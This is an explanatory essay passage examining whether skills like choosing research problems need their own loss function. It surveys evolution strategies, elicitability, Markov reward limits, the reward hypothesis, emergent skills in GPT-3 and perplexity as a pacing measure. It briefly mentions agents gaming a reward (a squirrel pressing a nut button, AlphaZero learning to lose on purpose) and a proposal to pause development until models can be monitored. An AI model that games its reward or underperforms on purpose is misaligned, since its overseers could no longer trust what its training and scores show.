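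Those comparisons haven't held up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution code with a different implementation of GRPO, and GRPO won seven of eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were small, but on Countdown a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with evolution strategies. One Qwen model reached 56.4% on Countdown with GRPO, compared with at most 14.8% with GRPO in the earlier paper. This difference suggests that much of the original advantage of evolution strategies came from how the earlier researchers set up GRPO.

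Abdi and colleagues also found that the Qwen model got worse at a common-sense test as evolution training continued, even after its Countdown score had stopped improving. Ba and colleagues dispute that this is a general problem. In their experiments, evolution strategies moved the parameters more than 40 times as far as GRPO did, but the models mostly kept their other abilities, and they blame the earlier result on overfitting to a small training set. They also found that GRPO improved single-try accuracy more, while evolution strategies did better when a model had 16 or 32 tries to get one correct answer. The differences were often only a point or two, and evolution strategies slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's single-try accuracy.

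Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, greatly reduced the computation the method needs by giving the random changes a simple structure that graphics processors can handle in bulk. Their system, EGGROLL, trained a small language model from scratch using only 8-bit integers, with as many as 1,048,576 copies per update. Such integer arithmetic doesn't provide a useful gradient for backpropagation. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation. However, the largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which works poorly for transformers.

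EGGROLL looks more practical for improving an existing model. With the same hardware and running time, it took a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35% on Countdown, where GRPO reached 23%. It also raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) has since halved the number of evaluations needed for each random change. At equal running time, the new version improved on EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings and was not significantly worse in any.

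It is still unclear why so few copies are enough to train billions of parameters. Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer copies, and suggest that many small changes to a large pretrained model would improve it. That would also explain why training from scratch, which starts without this advantage, took many more copies.

### Correct derivatives that mislead

Even when a score has a derivative, the derivative can be a poor guide for training. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, studied systems that apply the same operation repeatedly, such as a physics simulator advancing in small steps. The chain rule multiplies one factor per step. If each factor is 1.1, the product after 100 steps is about 13,800, and if each is 0.9, it is about 0.00003. In a chaotic system, where tiny initial differences grow large, the product explodes. *On the difficulty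 of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that this is unavoidable for the popular kinds of recurrent network (networks that feed their state back into themselves) when their behaviour is chaotic.

Metz and colleagues found the problem in a simulated four-legged robot, a neural network trained to act as an optimizer, and a model of disks packed into a box. For the robot, the loss averaged over random variation looked smooth, but the variance of its gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps, so averaging more samples soon took too much computation. A black-box estimate, which uses only the values of the loss, can be more accurate in such cases, although it gets worse as the number of parameters grows. For the learned optimizer, however, they plotted an unstable direction chosen from ten candidates, and many of the others were well behaved.

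Jumps cause a different error. When a ball is thrown toward a wall, the distance it travels jumps at the angle where it just clears the wall, but the slope on either side of that angle does not reflect the jump. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect with a step function, which behaves just like the 0–1 loss. Averaging the true slopes of the noisy copies gives zero because each slope is zero. The estimate looks certain because the samples agree perfectly, but it is wrong. An estimate based on the copies' scores is correct on average.

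Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the function continuous but may not help much, because the slope is enormous in a narrow region that samples rarely hit. Suh and colleagues compare this to a quantity that is almost always 0 and very occasionally huge. If it is 1,000 once in a thousand draws, its average is 1, but most small samples contain only zeros. Rare rewards cause the same sampling problem, but here it affects a function that is differentiable almost everywhere.

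It is less certain how often this matters in practice. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect in the original test problems, but it seemed to play a minimal role on standard robotics tasks. There, they got strong results by combining the two kinds of estimate, weighting whichever was less noisy at each step more heavily.

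### What is left of the premise

These methods do have a differentiable objective, as a defender of premise 2 could point out, because expected reward changes smoothly with the parameters even if the reward itself doesn't. But this makes the premise too weak for the argument. Averaging over a model's random choices gives a differentiable objective for practically any score, including whether a program passes or fails and whether a person answers yes or no. If "cannot be written as a loss" means only that the score has no derivative, then step 4 does not follow.

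Training needs a score that differs among the attempts the model is likely to make. A system that had never finished a proof about the mutilated chessboard would first need someone or something to supply easier puzzles or partial credit.

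## Are there goals that no loss or reward function can express?

Researchers have proved that some targets have no loss function and some tasks have no reward function, but each proof restricts what the score can depend on, for example to a single outcome or to the agent's current situation. Most of the obstacles go away once the score can depend on more, so if premise 3 means that no score exists, the proofs support it less than they seem to.

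### No loss function picks out the variance

A model that predicts a number learns some summary of the possible outcomes, and the loss determines which summary. Suppose a shop sells no umbrellas on 60% of days and ten on the other 40%. If the forecast has to be the same every day, a forecast of 4, the mean, gives the lowest average squared error, while a forecast of 0, the median, gives the lowest average absolute error.

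A badly matched loss can make a poor forecaster look good. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and always gave the true mean, while another predicted 0.05 every day. The first had a lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the second had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

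Statisticians call a summary elicitable if some loss has its lowest expected value only at that summary. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains that without such a loss, forecasters have no incentive to report the summary truthfully. The mean and the median are both elicitable. Gneiting restates Osband's condition that if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable summary, any mixture of them must have that value too.

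Variance, which measures how spread out the outcomes are, fails this test. An outcome certain to be 0 has variance 0, and so does an outcome certain to be 1. If a fair coin decides between the two, the variance is 0.25.

No loss can train a model to report the variance correctly in every case. Let S(v, y) be the loss for reporting a variance of v when the outcome is y. If the outcome is certain to be 0, the variance is 0, so S(v, 0) must be lowest at v = 0. If the outcome is certain to be 1, the variance is again 0, so S(v, 1) must also be lowest at v = 0. For a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1, the expected loss is the average of S(v, 0) and S(v, 1), so it is lowest at v = 0 too. The model therefore reports 0 when the true variance is 0.25.

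A model can still learn the variance by learning the mean of y and the mean of y², since squared error is a suitable loss for any average. The variance is the mean of y² minus the square of the mean of y. In the coin example, both means are 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) restates the result that a one-to-one transformation of an elicitable summary is also elicitable. The mean and variance are therefore elicitable as a pair, even though the variance alone is not.

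The proof also assumes that the loss uses only one outcome at a time. If the data contain two independent outcomes from the same distribution, half their squared difference averages to the variance, so a model can learn the variance by predicting that quantity with squared error. Two flips of the coin differ half the time, so the average is again 0.25.

Gneiting's other examples have similar solutions. The sum of two different quantiles generally isn't elicitable, but each quantile is, so a model can learn them separately and add them. Conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance, is roughly the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. It isn't elicitable either, but a model can first learn the cutoff for the worst cases and then the average loss beyond it.

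### Uncertainty about one's own knowledge

A model that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads may have trained on thousands of tosses of a fair coin, or it may have no information about the coin. Researchers call the randomness of the toss aleatoric uncertainty and the lack of knowledge about the coin epistemic uncertainty. Cross-entropy and squared error both train a model to give the right probability of heads, but neither measures the epistemic uncertainty in that probability.

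Some researchers have tried to train this directly by having a network predict a distribution over the coin's possible biases. Ideally, the distribution would be flat before the first toss and would narrow as tosses accumulate. A common loss for this takes the ordinary loss at each possible bias and averages it over the predicted distribution.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved that this loss encourages false certainty. With squared error, the averaged loss equals the loss at the distribution's mean plus its variance. Say a coin has landed heads in seven of ten tosses. One model puts all its probability on a 0.7 chance of heads, and another splits it equally between 0.5 and 0.9. Both have a mean of 0.7, but the second model's loss is 0.04 higher on every toss, whichever way the coin lands. The loss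 is therefore lowest for a model that puts all its probability on a single value, however little data it has. After a single toss that lands heads, that value is 1, meaning that the coin always lands heads.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from a flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues simulated the results for a fair coin, measuring the stated uncertainty on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (a flat distribution):

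| Weight on the penalty | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

With a weight of 0.1 or 10, the uncertainty falls as data accumulate, as it should, but the amount depends on a weight somebody has to choose. The results were similar for a coin that landed heads only 5% of the time. Bengs and colleagues proved that the loss fails if the weight is too low or too high, although their proofs don't rule out a range in between that works.

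Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argued that the problem extends beyond particular losses. For example, one person may be sure that a coin is fair, while another is sure that it has either two heads or two tails and thinks each equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. For any given report, a loss that compares the report with one toss therefore has the same expected value for both people. The same report is best for both despite their different beliefs, so no such loss can make a faithful report the uniquely best choice for everyone.

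Their theorem covers classification and the prediction of numbers, under conditions they describe as not entirely exhaustive. One part of it seems too strong. It implies that if a continuous loss falls exactly when the average predicted probability of the actual outcome rises, a faithful report cannot always minimise it. Squared error applied to the average probability is a counterexample, since a faithful report does minimise it. But every other report with the same average does equally well, so minimising this loss does not require a model to state its uncertainty faithfully, and the broader conclusion still holds.

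Two tosses of the same coin would distinguish the two beliefs, because a fair coin gives matching results half the time and the trick coin gives them every time. A loss that scores predictions about pairs could use this difference. In most machine learning data, though, each input appears only once. A photograph has one label, and nobody can draw a second label from the same source of randomness.

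Bengs and colleagues conclude that this kind of learning has to be Bayesian. The model starts from a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing any data, and updates it by the rules of probability. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the standard deviation of the estimated bias is about 0.13 after seven heads in ten tosses and about 0.014 after 700 heads in 1,000. The uncertainty shrinks properly, but it comes from the choice of prior and the update calculation, and no loss on individual tosses has to reward it.

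A network can also learn to copy the result of such a calculation. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) accepts that the 2023 argument holds for losses that score single outcomes, but points out that it doesn't cover training that compares the predicted distribution with a target distribution, which someone or something has to supply first. The question is still open to the extent that researchers keep proposing and testing methods. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) examines how well calibrated such predictions are and cites a position paper from February 2026 whose title calls existing methods "fundamentally incomplete".

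Of this group, these results are the most relevant to research ability, since a good researcher needs to know what they don't know. A model can still learn how often its answers are right, because cross-entropy can train on whether each answer was right.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

The standard reward in reinforcement learning, called a Markov reward, depends only on the agent's current situation, its action, and sometimes the situation that follows. It can't depend on earlier events unless the description of the current situation includes them.

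Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found a very small task that no such reward can express. Imagine an agent that visits a left room and then a right room, and presses button A or button B in each. The designer accepts any policy that presses different buttons in the two rooms. Suppose the reward is 1 for pressing A in the left room, 1 for pressing B in the right room, and 0 otherwise:

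| Left room | Right room | Accepted? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Yes | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B | A | Yes | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| A | A | No | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| B | B | No | 0 + 1 = 1 |

One accepted policy gets the highest total and the other gets the lowest. Choosing different rewards won't help, because there are only four, one for each button in each room, and each appears once among the accepted policies and once among the rejected ones. The two accepted totals therefore add up to the same number as the two rejected totals. If both accepted policies scored higher than both rejected ones, the accepted sum would have to be larger, which is impossible.

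This argument assumes the agent visits the same rooms whichever button it presses. Abel and colleagues showed that the task remains inexpressible even if the buttons affect where the agent goes, regardless of how the designer discounts later rewards. A more natural example is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition for a set of policies to be the best ones under some Markov reward. Each situation must have a list of allowed actions, and every combination of allowed actions must be acceptable. The robot's task breaks this condition, because going up in one square and left in the next combines two acceptable policies into an unacceptable one.

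The same condition rules out tasks that require randomness. No Markov reward makes it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The expected reward of a random choice is an average of the rewards for the three moves, so always playing one of those moves must do at least as well. A designer could add a bonus for being unpredictable, but it would depend on the agent's probabilities and not just on the move it made.

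Even randomly chosen tasks, not just carefully constructed puzzles, can be impossible to express with a reward. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In almost every setting they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient method that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The designer must know the environment to use it, and a task that has a suitable reward in each of several environments may have no single reward that works in all of them.

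This matters less for training, because someone who needs an agent to do the task usually needs just one acceptable policy. The reward in the table would train an agent to press A and then B, which the designer accepts. A reward fails only if it has to rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

A small amount of memory also removes the obstacle. If the agent's situation in the right room includes which button it pressed in the left room, the reward can be 1 for pressing a different button and 0 for pressing the same one. Both accepted policies then get 1 and both rejected policies get 0. Language models trained on a checker's scores already have this kind of reward, because the checker scores the complete answer and can easily test whether two words in it differ.

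### When can a reward express a goal?

The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. It concerns whether a reward can express a goal, not whether maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles that lead to different histories with known probabilities. A Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

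- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is at least as good as Y, this is still true when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third option.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
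- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor from 0 to 1, which can depend on the step but not on the futures.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the mid-twentieth century that the conditions other than temporal γ-indifference are enough to give every history a value, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. Temporal γ-indifference lets that value break down into rewards for individual steps:

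u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

Here t is a step, h is the history that follows it, u is the value of a history, r is the reward for the step, and γ (gamma) is the discount on what follows. Bowling and colleagues have also written the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The two-room task violates temporal γ-indifference. After pressing A, it is better to press B next, and after pressing B, it is better to press A, so the first press reverses which button is preferred. Multiplying a difference by a nonnegative factor can shrink or remove it, but cannot reverse it.

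If a goal breaks only this condition, a reward still exists. The reward for each step is how much that step changes the value of the whole history. This reward may depend on everything that happened before, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory might not be able to compute it. For the two rooms, remembering one button is enough. Some goals that involve risk also need memory. Suppose a player receives 0 or 1 points at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. A player who cares enough about a steady total should add 1 after receiving 0 and add 0 after receiving 1, so the total is always 1. A reward can express this only if the description of the situation includes the first result.

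Memory doesn't help with some goals that include a limit. Suppose a delivery service wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the chance of an accident at 10% or less. Plan X makes 100 deliveries with no risk, and plan Y makes 200 with a 20% risk. The service has to prefer X, because Y exceeds the limit. Now suppose it tosses a coin each morning and stays closed if the coin lands tails. Plan X then averages 50 deliveries with no risk, and plan Y averages 100 with a 10% risk. Y is now within the limit, so the service should prefer it, and this reversal violates independence.

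A single reward would have to make each accident count as much as some number of deliveries lost, c. X would beat Y only if c were more than 500, but with the coin toss, Y would beat X only if c were less than 500, so no value of c gives both results. However, the service has still written its goal down completely, as one number to maximise and another to keep below a limit, and a training program can track both.

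A person who truly cannot compare two things violates the completeness condition, though a person who is indifferent between them does not. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers consider impossible to compare. They don't regard inconsistent human behaviour as a counterexample in itself, since people can pursue a coherent goal badly.

When all five conditions hold, a person who can consistently compare short histories, and gambles between them, has in effect already specified a reward and doesn't need to invent a formula for it. Bowling and colleagues describe an efficient procedure that builds the reward from these comparisons. It sorts the histories from worst to best and then, for each history, finds the gamble between the worst and the best that is equally good.

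### An objective for general intelligence

Some people consider general intelligence itself too vague to express as an objective. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote one down in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reviewed definitions from psychology and concluded that most of them describe an ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ))·V(π, μ)

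Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is never more than 1. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

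Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that an intelligent agent should expect the world to be simple unless it has evidence otherwise, and that a test should reward that expectation on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Someone who disagrees with the weights can write down different ones.

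No program can compute this measure exactly. That would require finding the shortest program that describes each environment, which depends on whether shorter programs eventually finish, and no general method can determine that. The measure also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a program can approach the answer but never reach it in finite time. For this reason, they consider it difficult to turn into a practical test.

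The measure therefore has a different problem from the variance or the two-room task. The objective is fully specified, but a system can train only on an approximation to it, as in Simon's example of chess.

### Judgements about research

None of these theorems is about formulating problems, designing metrics or discovering learning paradigms. To support premise 3 with one of them, someone would have to show that judgements about research have the structure that the theorem rules out. Some of these judgements may have that structure. For example, a laboratory that wants the most valuable results it can get, while keeping the chance of a wasted year below 10%, has the same kind of goal as the delivery service and would need two scores instead of one.

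Completeness may be a better basis for the objection. Experts could reasonably refuse to say whether a question in topology is better than one in ecology, and a single reward that ranked the two would misrepresent their view. But the theorem is about representing every preference exactly. If the experts can say which of two topology questions is better, those judgements provide a score for training, though not one that covers every pair of questions.

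## Does a skill need its own loss function to be learned?

If nobody could score a researcher's choice of questions, even roughly, Step 4 would still need the further assumption that a system can learn a skill only from a loss that measures that skill. The main evidence against this assumption is that language models learn many other skills in their first stage of training, which uses one loss that measures only how well they predict text.

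### How predicting words rewards other skills

In this first stage, known as pretraining, the model reads a very large body of text and predicts each token from the tokens before it. The loss is cross-entropy, averaged over all T tokens:

ℓ = −(1/T)·Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the sum, and a token with a probability of 1/8 adds three. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that storing the text with the model's help takes the same number of bits, so pretraining directly optimises how well the model compresses text.

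Training a model to predict the next word can teach it to translate, even though the loss function has no term for translation. Suppose the training text contains "The cat is sleeping" followed by the same sentence in French, and the model has reached "Le chat". A model that can translate might give "dort" a probability of 0.8, while a model that has learned only which French words are common might give it 0.01. The first model's loss on that word is about 0.3 bits and the second's is about 6.6, so gradient descent tends to change the parameters in ways that improve translation. Learning to add lowers the loss in the same way, because it helps the model predict the number after "17 + 25 =".

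The loss also rewards learning from examples in the text. If a page lists made-up words with their plurals, a model that works out the rule from the first few lines will predict the later ones better, even if no other page uses that rule.

Learning any one skill may reduce the average loss very little. If only one token in a million depends on translation, learning to translate reduces it by about six millionths of a bit, and a small model may do better to use its parameters for more common patterns. A model can also reduce the loss without learning the skill, for example by memorising "17 + 25 = 42" instead of learning to add. The formula therefore doesn't determine which skills a given model will learn.

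### Arithmetic in GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown, Mann and colleagues, reports an early test of whether a skill needs its own loss function. The researchers studied GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict the next token. They gave it 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each type, with and without solved examples in the prompt. The model's parameters were the same in both conditions.

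| Problem | Correct with no examples | Correct with several examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 77% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34% | 80% |
| Four-digit addition | 4% | 26% |
| Five-digit addition | 1% | 9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 20% | 29% |

Memorisation explains little of this. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Some of the model's mistakes looked like failures to carry a 1, which is an error of calculation rather than memory. The improvement from 34% to 80% also shows that the model used the examples in the prompt. Size mattered too, since a version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right only about half the time.

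GPT-3 learned to add small numbers without a loss function for addition. One such case is logically enough to refute the inference in step 4. The inference fails even if no score exists for the skill, as long as the skill helps with something else that has a score.

Models that learn addition from next-token prediction show that a skill can be trained without its own loss function. Addition may be an easy case, because the training text is full of sums and the next token shows whether the answer was right, but this affects only how likely the skill is to appear. The AI systems behind the mathematical proofs of 2026 did much harder mathematics, but their training also included reinforcement learning, so they are weaker evidence of what prediction alone can produce.

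### Evolution and "Reward is enough"

People often make the same point with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. It produced physicists without ever selecting for physics, and physicists choose problems, design measurements and invent new ways of learning. According to premise 3, these skills have no objective.

The analogy has gaps. Natural selection isn't gradient descent, so it can't show what gradients can train. It also didn't produce physics directly, since people with much the same genes lived for tens of thousands of years without it. A physicist learns the subject within one lifetime, mostly from other people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimates in *Response to Blake Richards* (2022) that well over 90% of the brain's volume runs algorithms that learn within a lifetime. He thinks the genes more or less fix the rest, which supplies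 innate drives that work roughly like loss functions. On that view, evolution is more like searching for a good learner and its loss functions than like training one model.

It is also hard to tell from evolution how likely a skill like science is to emerge as a by-product. Selection acted on millions of species, and only one of them does science. Only a species with something like science could ask the question, so we would see at least one success no matter how rare they are.

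In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton hypothesised that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is food. To get enough food, the squirrel has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, climb, plan for winter and deal with rivals, so none of these abilities needs its own reward.

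Vamplew and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number represents conflicting goals poorly and that some agents need several rewards at once. The delivery service with an accident limit has conflicting goals of this kind. But accepting this point changes the argument little, because with two broad rewards, most skills would still have no reward of their own.

A more damaging problem is that the skills an agent learns depend heavily on its environment. If a button dispensed unlimited nuts, the same reward would teach a squirrel to press the button. Silver and colleagues also don't guarantee how much experience an agent needs, and an agent that never earns a reward learns nothing from it, as Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding experiments showed. The hypothesis of Silver and colleagues makes it plausible that a broad reward can produce skills it doesn't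 name, but leaves open whether any particular agent will learn them in a practical amount of time.

### Doing a task and building something that does it

Byrnes was answering Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher who doubts that one system could do everything people want. In a podcast interview, Richards cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm beats all others on every possible task. Suppose a learner has seen 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict the next digit. If all sequences are equally likely, half of those that start this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so every learner is right half the time, whether or not it notices the pattern.

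Richards accepted that the tasks people care about are a small and much less strange set, for which no such proof exists. He still suspected that systems would have to specialise to some extent, and that no single system would fold proteins, manage traffic, make new materials and also chat about your grandmother's visit.

Byrnes replied that a general system needs to be able to build something for each task, rather than do each task itself. Designing and building a system that folds proteins has a good deal in common with designing and building one that directs traffic, even though the tasks themselves have little in common. He imagines giving the young mathematician John von Neumann the relevant literature, a computer cluster and 30 years for each problem, and thinks it plausible that von Neumann would succeed at several.

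If Byrnes is right, a system could acquire many skills without a separate loss for each by learning to solve problems in general and then training or writing specialised tools. We still wouldn't know which loss would produce that general skill. His evidence that such a system is possible comes from people, and he and Richards already agreed that an AI could in principle do whatever a brain can.

Byrnes also stresses that what a system learns depends heavily on its loss. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learns to win at chess with one reward, but with another it would learn to lose on purpose just as skillfully. He argues that nobody knows which losses would give a brain-like AI the motives people want it to have. A broad objective can therefore produce unplanned abilities without producing the desired dispositions.

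### The same picture from two different networks

Two systems can also reach the same score with very different internal representations, and the difference may affect what they can learn next. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so running the network on every position draws the whole picture. Plotting the output of a single unit at every position also produces a picture, which let the researchers see what each unit contributed.

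One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures generated by neural networks. The site showed 15 images at a time, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the connections and weights of the parents' networks to make the next 15. Visitors had no fixed target and picked whatever looked interesting. One line of descent produced an image of a skull.

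Kumar and colleagues then gave random weights to a network with the same layout as the Picbreeder network and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The trained network drew an effectively identical picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output layer, and the units before it formed a disorganised patchwork.

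The researchers saw the difference when they varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights altered the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, but the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The researchers call the copy's structure a "fractured entangled representation" because it handles one idea in several disconnected places and mixes ideas that should be separate. They suspect that similar structure in large models harms generalisation, creativity and further learning.

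*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the underlying problem more formally. Two networks can be equivalent on all observed data and still behave differently when someone intervenes on their internal parts. A loss computed only from outputs can't distinguish them.

It is less clear what causes the difference, because the comparison changed several things at once. Picbreeder used evolution, human choices, networks that started small and grew, and no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution to produce the same disorder when it aims at one fixed target, and think gradient descent might avoid it if used to seek novelty, so they do not blame gradient descent as such. They also ruled out some simpler explanations by showing that the disorder remained with ReLU units and when they changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time.

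The choice of examples may exaggerate the contrast. Most networks of this type draw shapeless blobs, and the skull is one of thousands of pictures that visitors liked enough to keep. Breeding by small changes probably favours networks in which small changes give sensible pictures, and only the skull network, not its copy, was bred this way.

The result from pictures may not carry over to language models, because they are trained differently. The copied network trained on every pixel of one picture, so memorising a patch lowered its loss as much as learning a rule about symmetry would have. A language model trains mostly on text it has not seen before, where a general rule has an advantage. Kumar and colleagues' first example from language models is again GPT-3. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials, but with 3 chickens, 2 ducks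 and 4 geese it answered 10 every time. This suggests that its addition depended on what it was adding, although three trials of two questions are weak evidence. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such failures are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the internal disorder could remain.

### Does prediction teach too much?

The 2025 essay *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* accepts that prediction teaches models to generalise, but argues that they learn every pattern in the data, whether or not anyone cares about it. A model trained to predict the moves in all recorded chess games would learn to play well, but also to play badly and follow the fashions of each decade. The essay compares several gigabytes of recorded games with the 3 or 4 megabytes taken up by Stockfish, a leading chess program, and concludes that at least 99.9% of the information in the games is irrelevant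 to winning.

A model trained to predict weak players' moves can still choose better moves than most of them do. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% are split equally among six mistakes. An accurate predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.1. If it always plays its most likely move, it plays the best one every time. This fails where most players make the same mistake, and training with a reward for winning would help there.

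The essay's author doubts that later training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, can fix the problem, because by then the model is limited to abstractions it has already learned. The essay also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem averages over all possible tasks and doesn't show how large the trade-off is among tasks people care about. One commenter pointed out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a weaker model can help train a stronger one. The author agreed that this might work for specific, objective judgements, and said the essay was an attempt to share a suspicion, not a proof.

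The essay makes the testable prediction that newer self-supervised models will barely improve at unfamiliar games as complex as chess, even as their loss keeps falling. It also forecast more broadly that such models would keep failing at novel, difficult problems. The mathematical results of 2026 count heavily against that broader forecast for the systems people use, since an open problem has no solution in the training data. But those results don't test the claim about games, or show what training on prediction would have achieved without reinforcement learning.

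### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using prediction loss as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

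OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) puts it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving.

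A loss on held-out code thus fell as mathematical ability rose, although the loss doesn't measure mathematics. But people matched loss levels to abilities only afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. The measurements also have problems. The held-out sample is small, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact.

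Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it misses everything the model later learns from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

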